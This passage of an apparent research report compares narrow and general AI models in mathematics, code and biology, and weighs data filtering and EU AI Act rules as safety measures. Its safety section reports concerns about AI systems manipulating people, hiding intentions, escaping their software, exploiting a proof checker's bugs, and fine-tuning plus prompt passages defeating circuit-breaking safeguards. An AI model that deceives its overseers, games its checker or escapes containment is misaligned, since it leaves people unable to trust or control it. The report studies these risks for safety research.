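But unlike Go, where every game starts from an empty board, practice at proving requires a supply of problems, and people have written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language. So Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, to translate about 1 million problems into Lean. By translating each problem many times, it produced about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations were useful too, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. The translation took more computing power than AlphaProof's practice, about 100,000 days on one of Google's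 AI chips compared with about 80,000.

AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Here too, AlphaProof had help with everything except the proofs. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof then trained for two to three days on variants that Gemini had helped generate.

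AlphaProof and Gemini, which translated problems into Lean for it, were both weakest in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. With the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, Gemini's translations were correct for 76.9% in number theory, 81.3% in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics. Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with too little good practice in combinatorics. Another possible explanation is that combinatorics is awkward to express in Lean, which would hurt both systems.

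### The lead of general models

The strongest recent results in mathematics come from general language models. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the unrounded score as 97.6%. According to OpenAI, the model also leads in software engineering, science and office work.

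Progress on this test was fast. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier general model, though on an older version of the problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have inflated GPT-5.4 Pro's score, since the model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen. There is no such breakdown here for Astra.

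A nearly perfect test score doesn't mean that a model has mastered the field. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%. No mathematician had settled these conjectures either, so the low score doesn't place Astra below human experts.

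In programming, general models took the lead earlier. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) already described GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two other general models as state of the art in coding, although their developers had not specifically trained them on large code corpora. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), the report on the previous version, tested models on 180 recent contest problems. GPT-4-Turbo solved 40.6% of them. The largest DeepSeek-Coder model, which was trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code, and then trained to follow instructions, solved 27.8%.

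None of this proves that breadth caused the lead. The leading general models probably had far more computing power than any specialist model, and their broad training data includes plenty of code and mathematics. FrontierMath's problems are also written in prose, so it can't test a prover that accepts only Lean. A fair comparison would need two similar models, one trained on broad data and the other on narrow data.

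### Starting from a general model or from scratch

*Code Llama* (2023) reports a comparison of this kind. Code Llama began as Llama 2, a general model that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens, 80 billion of them code. Meta then trained it on another 500 billion tokens, about 85% code. For comparison, Meta also trained an identical 7-billion-parameter network from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. That network finished at the loss Code Llama had reached 240 billion tokens earlier, about halfway through, and the gap between them was still widening.

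So general training helped with code, but it took 2 trillion tokens to save, by this measure, 240 billion. That is worthwhile for a developer who already has a general model or is short of code. A developer in neither position might do better to use all the training tokens on code, but the experiment didn't test that.

The *Stable Code Technical Report* (2024) controls for one part of this, the amount of code. Its general model had already trained on 100 billion tokens of code and 3.9 trillion of other data. The comparison included those 100 billion tokens in the model's code total, and the models trained from scratch never caught up. This supports the idea that natural language helps a model learn code. But the general model had 3.9 trillion extra tokens of training, so the result applies mainly where code is scarce and computing power isn't, which might be true of a frontier run on code.

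A specialist model can make up for its narrow start with enough good data. The scores in the table come from *DeepSeek-Coder* and are percentages, measured before any training to follow instructions. HumanEval and MBPP both test the writing of short programs, and the HumanEval score is an average over eight programming languages.

| Model | Starting point | Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
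| Code Llama | General model | 34 billion | 41.0 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Scratch | 6.7 billion | 44.7 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Scratch | 33 billion | 50.3 | 66.0 |

The smaller DeepSeek-Coder beat a Code Llama model five times its size. But DeepSeek-Coder had trained on more than three times as much code, and DeepSeek credits the quality of its data for similar results on another test, so starting from scratch was not itself an advantage.

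DeepSeek later rebuilt its 7-billion-parameter model as version 1.5, this time starting from its own general model and training on 2 trillion more tokens. The new version was slightly worse at programming than the old one, but better at mathematics and at understanding language. With that much code-heavy data, starting from a general model no longer improved programming, but it did help with the related skills that the rebuild was meant to improve. The old version had solved 43.2% of GSM8K's school problems and 19.2% of the harder MATH set by writing programs. For version 1.5, DeepSeek also dropped a training exercise in which the model fills gaps in the middle of a file, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

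Further specialisation can lower performance on problems that are hard to understand. Meta trained a version of Code Llama on 100 billion more tokens, mostly Python, and tested it on APPS, a set of programming problems with long descriptions. *Code Llama* reports slightly lower scores on the easier problems, where the description is often harder to understand than the program is to write, and higher scores on competition problems. The detailed scores show this pattern only for the version with 34 billion parameters, whose success rate with five attempts per problem fell from 32.8% to 28.9% at the introductory level and rose from 2.9% to 3.5% at the competition level. The two smaller Python versions improved at every level.

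### Skills that depend on simpler skills

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives one possible reason why a model might need other data to learn a skill that its own domain often requires. The paper studies what happens when one skill builds on others, whereas the quantization model, from earlier work that Michaud also led, treats skills as independent.

The inputs in its main experiment are strings of bits. The first four bits are switches, each assigned its own four of the 64 data bits that follow. If only one switch is on, the network must classify the number of 1s among that switch's four data bits as odd or even. If all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 assigned bits together.

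The combined task is very hard to learn directly, because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 bits still gets only half the answers right. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. But a network that can already do the four simple tasks only has to combine their answers. For example, if the four counts are odd, even, odd and odd, the total is odd.

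Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 learned the combined task, most of them in fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

These networks had two hidden layers, so the first could work out the four simple answers and the second could combine them. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combined task from the broad data, and they took longer. Widening that layer to match the deeper network's parameter count didn't help. Even the shallow networks did better than those trained only on the combined task, so the simple tasks must also help in some way that doesn't depend on a second layer.

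The broad data in this experiment added only the components of the target skill, not unrelated subjects. Many real domains already contain their own components. GitHub, for example, has plenty of beginners' exercises alongside its operating systems. The result is more worrying for a corpus that leaves out the basics, as a collection of mathematics research papers would. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real data. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

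### Where a specialist needs outside skills

If a domain depends on skills that a model would learn badly or not at all from that domain's data, a developer who trains only on that data to limit spillover into other domains would also limit the model's performance inside the domain. The severity of this trade-off varies by domain.

| Domain | Where the problems come from | What decides whether an answer is right | Role of human language |
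| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go and chess | Self-play from a fixed starting position | The rules of the game | None |
| Protein structure | Sequences found in nature | Laboratory measurements | None |
| Formal proof | Mostly people, through translation into Lean | Lean | Most problems begin in it |
| Software | Users and employers | Automatic tests, where they exist | Most requests are written in it |

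Automatic scoring makes narrow training much easier, because a system can practise without people. But it doesn't explain why specialist systems lead in some domains and not others. Lean scores proofs perfectly, while AlphaFold was trained on only a limited stock of measurements. Fixed rules don't explain it either, since programming languages also have them.

How much a task relies on human language fits the four cases better, probably because it indicates how much of the required knowledge lies outside the domain. A Go position contains everything a player needs to know. But a programmer asked to make a web shop charge the right tax in Quebec has to know what the customer means, that Quebec is in Canada, and how its sales taxes work. A model trained only on strict code would lack most of this knowledge, however well it could program. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they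 differ in many other ways.

AlphaProof suggests that keeping the specialist narrow and having a general model prepare its problems can partly avoid the trade-off. The specialist then doesn't have to understand people, but someone still has to build and run the general model.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

Another workaround would be to train a model broadly, so it learns all the supporting skills, and then remove whatever the specialist doesn't need. Removing skills would be easy if each had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this kind of removal on networks that had learned two combined tasks, each built from three simple ones. They tried to keep one combined task and delete the other by pruning, which means removing neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the task they wanted to keep.

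In many networks, the two tasks were entangled. Even after the researchers had removed as many neurons as the wanted task could spare, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back depended on the random numbers at the start of training. They had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted task with an added penalty:

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

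Each group g contains the weights θᵢ that connect one neuron to the rest of the network. The penalty is smaller when some neurons have no weight than when many have a little, so it pushes the network to concentrate the task in a few neurons. In the network shown in detail, the unwanted task could not be recovered afterwards at any level of pruning.

Pruning also compared well with distillation, in which a small new network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Michaud and colleagues required every network to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruned networks reached that accuracy with fewer neurons and fewer training examples than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch.

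They then tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters. They removed between 50% and 95% of the neurons in its MLP layers, along with part of the channel that carries information between layers, and retrained what was left on Python files. For a given model size and amount of Python data, this gave a much lower loss than training a new model, with or without distillation from a larger Llama. As with Code Llama, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the general model. They didn't tune the training settings for each model size, and they call the result tentative.

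After moderate retraining, a Llama model that had lost randomly chosen parts did about as well as one that had lost the parts least relevant to Python. If Llama had a separate set of Python neurons, random pruning should have done more lasting damage, so its Python skill is probably spread across much of the network.

Michaud and colleagues relate this to uncertainty about what makes a model general. If generality comes from many separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to extract a few of them and get a strong specialist. If it comes from a single general method, as the scale view implies, it may be hard to build a specialist as strong as a general model without that method, and so without some of the generality. The pruning experiments can't settle this, partly because the researchers tested the pruned Llama models only on Python and didn't measure how much of the original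 model's other ability remained.

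## What proposals for safe narrow AI assume about data

Some AI safety researchers would accept a weaker specialist system if it couldn't deceive people or break into computers. They worry that a very capable system might use those abilities to pursue goals its developers never intended. A system that had never learned about people or computers would seem much safer, and controlling its training data is an obvious way to keep it from learning about them.

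### Limits on data and other limits

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the plan closest to a one-domain training run. In "STEM AI", developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside these subjects. A model that never learned how people behave should be much less able to trick them.

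Hubinger's proposal requires more than restricted data, because a model that reasons only about STEM could still create a second model that reasons about other things. Developers would also have to stop the model from running any optimisation process of its own, or ensure that any such process is myopic, meaning it doesn't plan beyond the immediate task. Hubinger expects both to be easier if the model has no representation of humans, because representing an agent may make a model more agent-like.

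Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, explain why it could be valuable for an AI to know little about people. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, its designs may only look good, and the engineers, who judge them by how they look, can't tell. If it knows only about transit, a design that looks good is more likely to be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is a better test of students who studied the subject than of students who studied past exams. They add that a system that models human psychology well can much more easily hack, hide its intentions and manipulate people, so a programming mistake in it could do more damage.

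Kumar and Garrabrant's argument against human models doesn't rule out broad training. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people, and such a world could contain many kinds of tasks. They would also like more work on safeguards that don't depend on training data, such as confinement and measures of an AI's side effects.

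*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes restricting AI systems by what they can do, not by what data they are trained on. Aguirre says that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee that they are secure. He would permit "Tool AI", systems that people use and control, and the tools he considers least problematic include some that are autonomous but not general. He argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI and are probably manageable in principle. A developer might try to comply by training on narrow data, but a model trained on genomes would face the same restriction as any other if it turned out to be highly intelligent, general and autonomous.

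### The argument for narrow data

Anyone who relies on narrow data for safety needs three premises:

1. Data from the domain is enough for superhuman work that people can use.
2. Spillover stays below a dangerous level, however large the model.
3. Small additions, such as fine-tuning, long prompts or access to tools, don't remove the limit.

STEM AI relies on all three assumptions, although its transparency tools are meant to catch some cases where the second fails. Aguirre's proposal relies on them only if a developer tries to meet its conditions by restricting the data.

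AlphaZero and AlphaFold support the claim that narrow systems can do superhuman or at least very valuable work. AlphaProof is a weaker example, because a general model wrote most of its practice problems. Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated this difficulty. Either people or a system that doesn't model people must turn useful tasks into precise ones that make no reference to people. If a general model does it, the developer has built the kind of system the plan was supposed to avoid.

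Even a perfect theorem prover might not help much with safety. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how proving theorems would lead to a better future, and some defenders of mathematics-only models concede they don't see how a superhuman proof assistant would protect the world from more dangerous AI.

Hubinger is more hopeful about STEM as a whole. Advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could cure major diseases and bring enormous economic benefits, and the developer could use the resulting advantage to invest in making other kinds of AI safe. But STEM AI couldn't help with that safety research, because making AI act as people want involves thinking about people. Hubinger warns that STEM AI could even increase the danger if the technology it produced made advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Using it to work on problems such as whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer,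 might help, but Hubinger considers this quite unclear.

### What each kind of data reveals

The premise about spillover requires only that a model not learn enough about people and computers to be dangerous. It is easier to defend because it allows the model to reason outside its domain. Evo 2, for example, can infer arbitrary rules about strings of bits, and that ability poses no threat. Even if the scale view is right about reasoning, a model trained on the right domain could therefore remain harmless.

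Mathematics is the best candidate for such a domain. Defenders of a mathematics-only model point out that no theorem implies the existence of a physical world, so the model would have no reason to suspect that it runs on a computer or that anyone operates it. A developer could even use no human data, only rules and self-play. Critics reply that nobody knows how to secure a computer even against human attackers, and that a program doesn't need to know much about everyday life to break out of the software that contains it. They also expect information to leak in, because developers will connect the model to other systems to measure it. They add that mathematicians will want to read its proofs, which would give it a much wider channel to the outside than yes-or-no answers.

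The defenders seem to be right about a proof assistant only slightly better than the best mathematicians. Breaking out of a program requires some knowledge of that program, and Peano's axioms, the basic rules of arithmetic, contain none. The critics' argument is stronger if the model also learns by practice. A prover trained by reinforcement learning submits millions of attempts to a proof checker, and if the checker has a bug that lets false proofs through, training will reward the model for finding it. The model could then learn something about software that was never in its data.

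Other domains reveal more, and they also differ in how much harm a model could do without leaving them.

| Training data | What it reveals about people | What it reveals about computers | Harm possible inside the domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal mathematics | Very little beyond which theorems interest them | The theory of computation, but few details of real machines | Breaking common encryption, if the model found a fast way to factor large numbers |
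| Code without comments or meaningful names | Some customs and institutions, such as calendars and tax brackets | A great deal | Finding and exploiting security flaws |
| Ordinary code | Much more, from names, comments and programmers' discussions | A great deal, with explanations | The same, with a better idea of who uses the software |
| Genomes | Their bodies, but not their minds | Nothing | Helping to design dangerous organisms |

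Ordinary code is a poor choice for training a model meant to know little about the world, because its names and comments describe so much of it. Defenders of narrow training accept this and suggest "dehumanising" the code by removing such clues. That would hide a lot about people but very little about computers, since programs are about computers. A model trained on the stripped code might still be excellent at breaking into servers, even if it couldn't write a convincing email.

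Kumar and Garrabrant note that even puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. No one knows how much a very large model could infer from such traces. A library of theorems shows what mathematicians find interesting and how they like to organise an argument, but that is far less than a model would need to manipulate mathematicians.

Narrow data doesn't address the problem in the last column of the table. A model trained only on biology can't talk anyone into releasing a pathogen, but it might help someone who already wants to. Making the model better at biology increases that risk. The usual remedy is to remove the domain's most dangerous material from the training data, as Brixi and colleagues did for Evo 2 by leaving out the viruses that infect plants and animals.

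### Whether removing data removes ability

Experiments with filtered data provide the best evidence on whether a model trained at scale remains ignorant of topics left out of its data. They reverse the one-domain experiment by removing one topic from a broad corpus.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

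The filtered models knew much less about the removed topic. They scored close to chance when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer separately. This method is harder to game than the original multiple-choice test, on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They used questions about harmless background knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the results concern facts and not the ability to carry out an attack.

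Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve nearby knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages. One version let the model read those tokens but did not train it to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

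Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was 7,000 times less when they replaced the tokens and about 30 times less when they filtered documents. The model also scored around chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology but not measurably worse in other subjects.

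The factor grew with model size, which is encouraging for proposals that need the limit to hold at frontier scale. But the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. If the factor stayed at 7,000, a filtered model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7 × 10²². That is roughly three times the compute O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models, and their unfiltered model correctly answered half the questions on the original four-choice biology test. The factor would probably be larger than 7,000 at frontier scale, but nobody has measured it anywhere near that scale.

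Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. They note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. In their own experiments, even small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A one-domain corpus can have an advantage here, since genomes contain no stray paragraphs about medicine or computer security, although a code corpus contains many.

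Removing the most obvious data for an ability doesn't always remove the ability. O'Brien and colleagues compare their results with other researchers' attempts to make models less toxic by removing toxic text, which worked less reliably. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can learn from almost any text. General reasoning is probably more like a tendency, and so is skill at manipulation, because nearly everything people write contains some evidence about how they think. That evidence would be very hard to filter out of a general corpus, which is a good reason to prefer STEM AI's approach of starting with data that contains little of it.

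### Fine-tuning, prompts and tools

The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the removed topic. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Developers who add safeguards after pretraining try to suppress knowledge the model already has, and a little fine-tuning often brings it back, while a model that never had the knowledge has to learn it.

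But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to fine-tune a model could cheaply continue for a few thousand more steps. They think good data may be the bigger obstacle. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be even harder to collect.

Scale may make retraining easier relative to pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones. This fits the finding by Hernandez and colleagues that larger models gain more from a small amount of new data. The transfer floor doesn't protect against retraining, because it describes a model that has seen no data from the second domain.

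Information supplied in the prompt was a more serious weakness. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the removed topic and put a passage containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models did well because they could read the facts in the passage, even though they hadn't learned them in training. An additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful topic, stopped the models from using the passages. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages, circuit breaking and every other defence they tried failed.

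The premise that small additions are harmless is most doubtful if the scale view is right and one-domain training yields general reasoning. A model that reasons well and lacks only information could become dangerous as soon as someone supplied that information, while one that couldn't reason outside its domain would need much more than a few pages of text.

Language is the main obstacle to a narrow model using a passage in its prompt. The filtered models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of English, so they could use a passage immediately. A model trained only on DNA couldn't, and a prompt is far too short for it to learn English from. The obstacle is much weaker for a model trained on ordinary code, because its training data includes millions of English comments.

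Proponents of filtering, including O'Brien and colleagues, reply that a person with a search engine can find the same passages without the model, so a model that only repeats them adds little danger. This argument is convincing for a model that looks up facts, but less so for one that can combine them in ways its user couldn't.

The other reply is to control access. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who may fine-tune it and which databases it may search. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. This could work well, but safety would then depend partly on the company's controls rather than on narrow data alone.

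Whether removing a subject from a model's training data makes the model harder to control seems to depend on how the data is filtered. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones, apparently because it only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Both models, however, had learned enough English to take instructions. Critics of proposals to keep AI systems from modeling humans object that human oversight requires a system to learn something about its overseers, and a model with no knowledge of people would be difficult to instruct in this way.

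### How the European Union separates general from narrow

A law that treats narrow models more leniently needs a test for which models are narrow. The EU's AI Act places special obligations on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained the model and publishing a summary of the training data. Under the Act's definition, such a model must display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Open Future, 2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) add a rule of thumb for applying this definition.

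According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset typically takes that much compute. The law firm Freshfields reports that a draft set the threshold at 10²² and that the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality.

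Neither condition settles whether a model is general-purpose. A model above the threshold can still be too narrow. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) cites the guidelines' examples of models trained only to transcribe speech or only to produce it. A model that doesn't meet the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it displays significant generality. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* stresses that the fundamental requirement is still the range of tasks a model can perform.

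The table applies the rule of thumb to three specialist models, ignoring whether anyone sells them in the EU. The compute figures for AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Coder are rough estimates from the 6ND rule, and the AlphaProof figure covers only the model's training on code and mathematical text.

| Model | Training compute | Output | Meets the criterion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | DNA sequences | No |
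| AlphaProof | 3 × 10²³ | Proof steps in Lean | Unclear, since Lean is text but not ordinary language |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion parameters | 4 × 10²³ | Code and English | Yes |

A code model that reasoned generally would therefore attract regulators' attention. Because it writes text, the Commission would presume that it was general-purpose, and the developer would have to show otherwise. A DNA model would not meet the criterion at any size. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate and reduce that risk. A DNA model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use 50 times that amount, but the presumption applies only to general-purpose models.

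The Act's definition could still cover such a model if someone demonstrated its generality. But the developer would have little reason to look for generality, since customers would buy the model for work in biology, and it would also be difficult to demonstrate. Evo 2's success with bit strings is evidence of some general reasoning, but hardly anyone would call it competence at a wide range of tasks. The definition is also based on what a model can do now, while the safety argument depends in part on what it could do after a small addition.

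If the developer later taught the model English, the resulting model would generate language and easily exceed the compute threshold, so it would meet the criterion. The rules are less clear if another company taught it. A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few companies could afford for a frontier model. The Commission wrote that rule for models that are already general-purpose, and its FAQ doesn't explain what happens when a modification that uses little compute turns a narrow model into a general one. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision.
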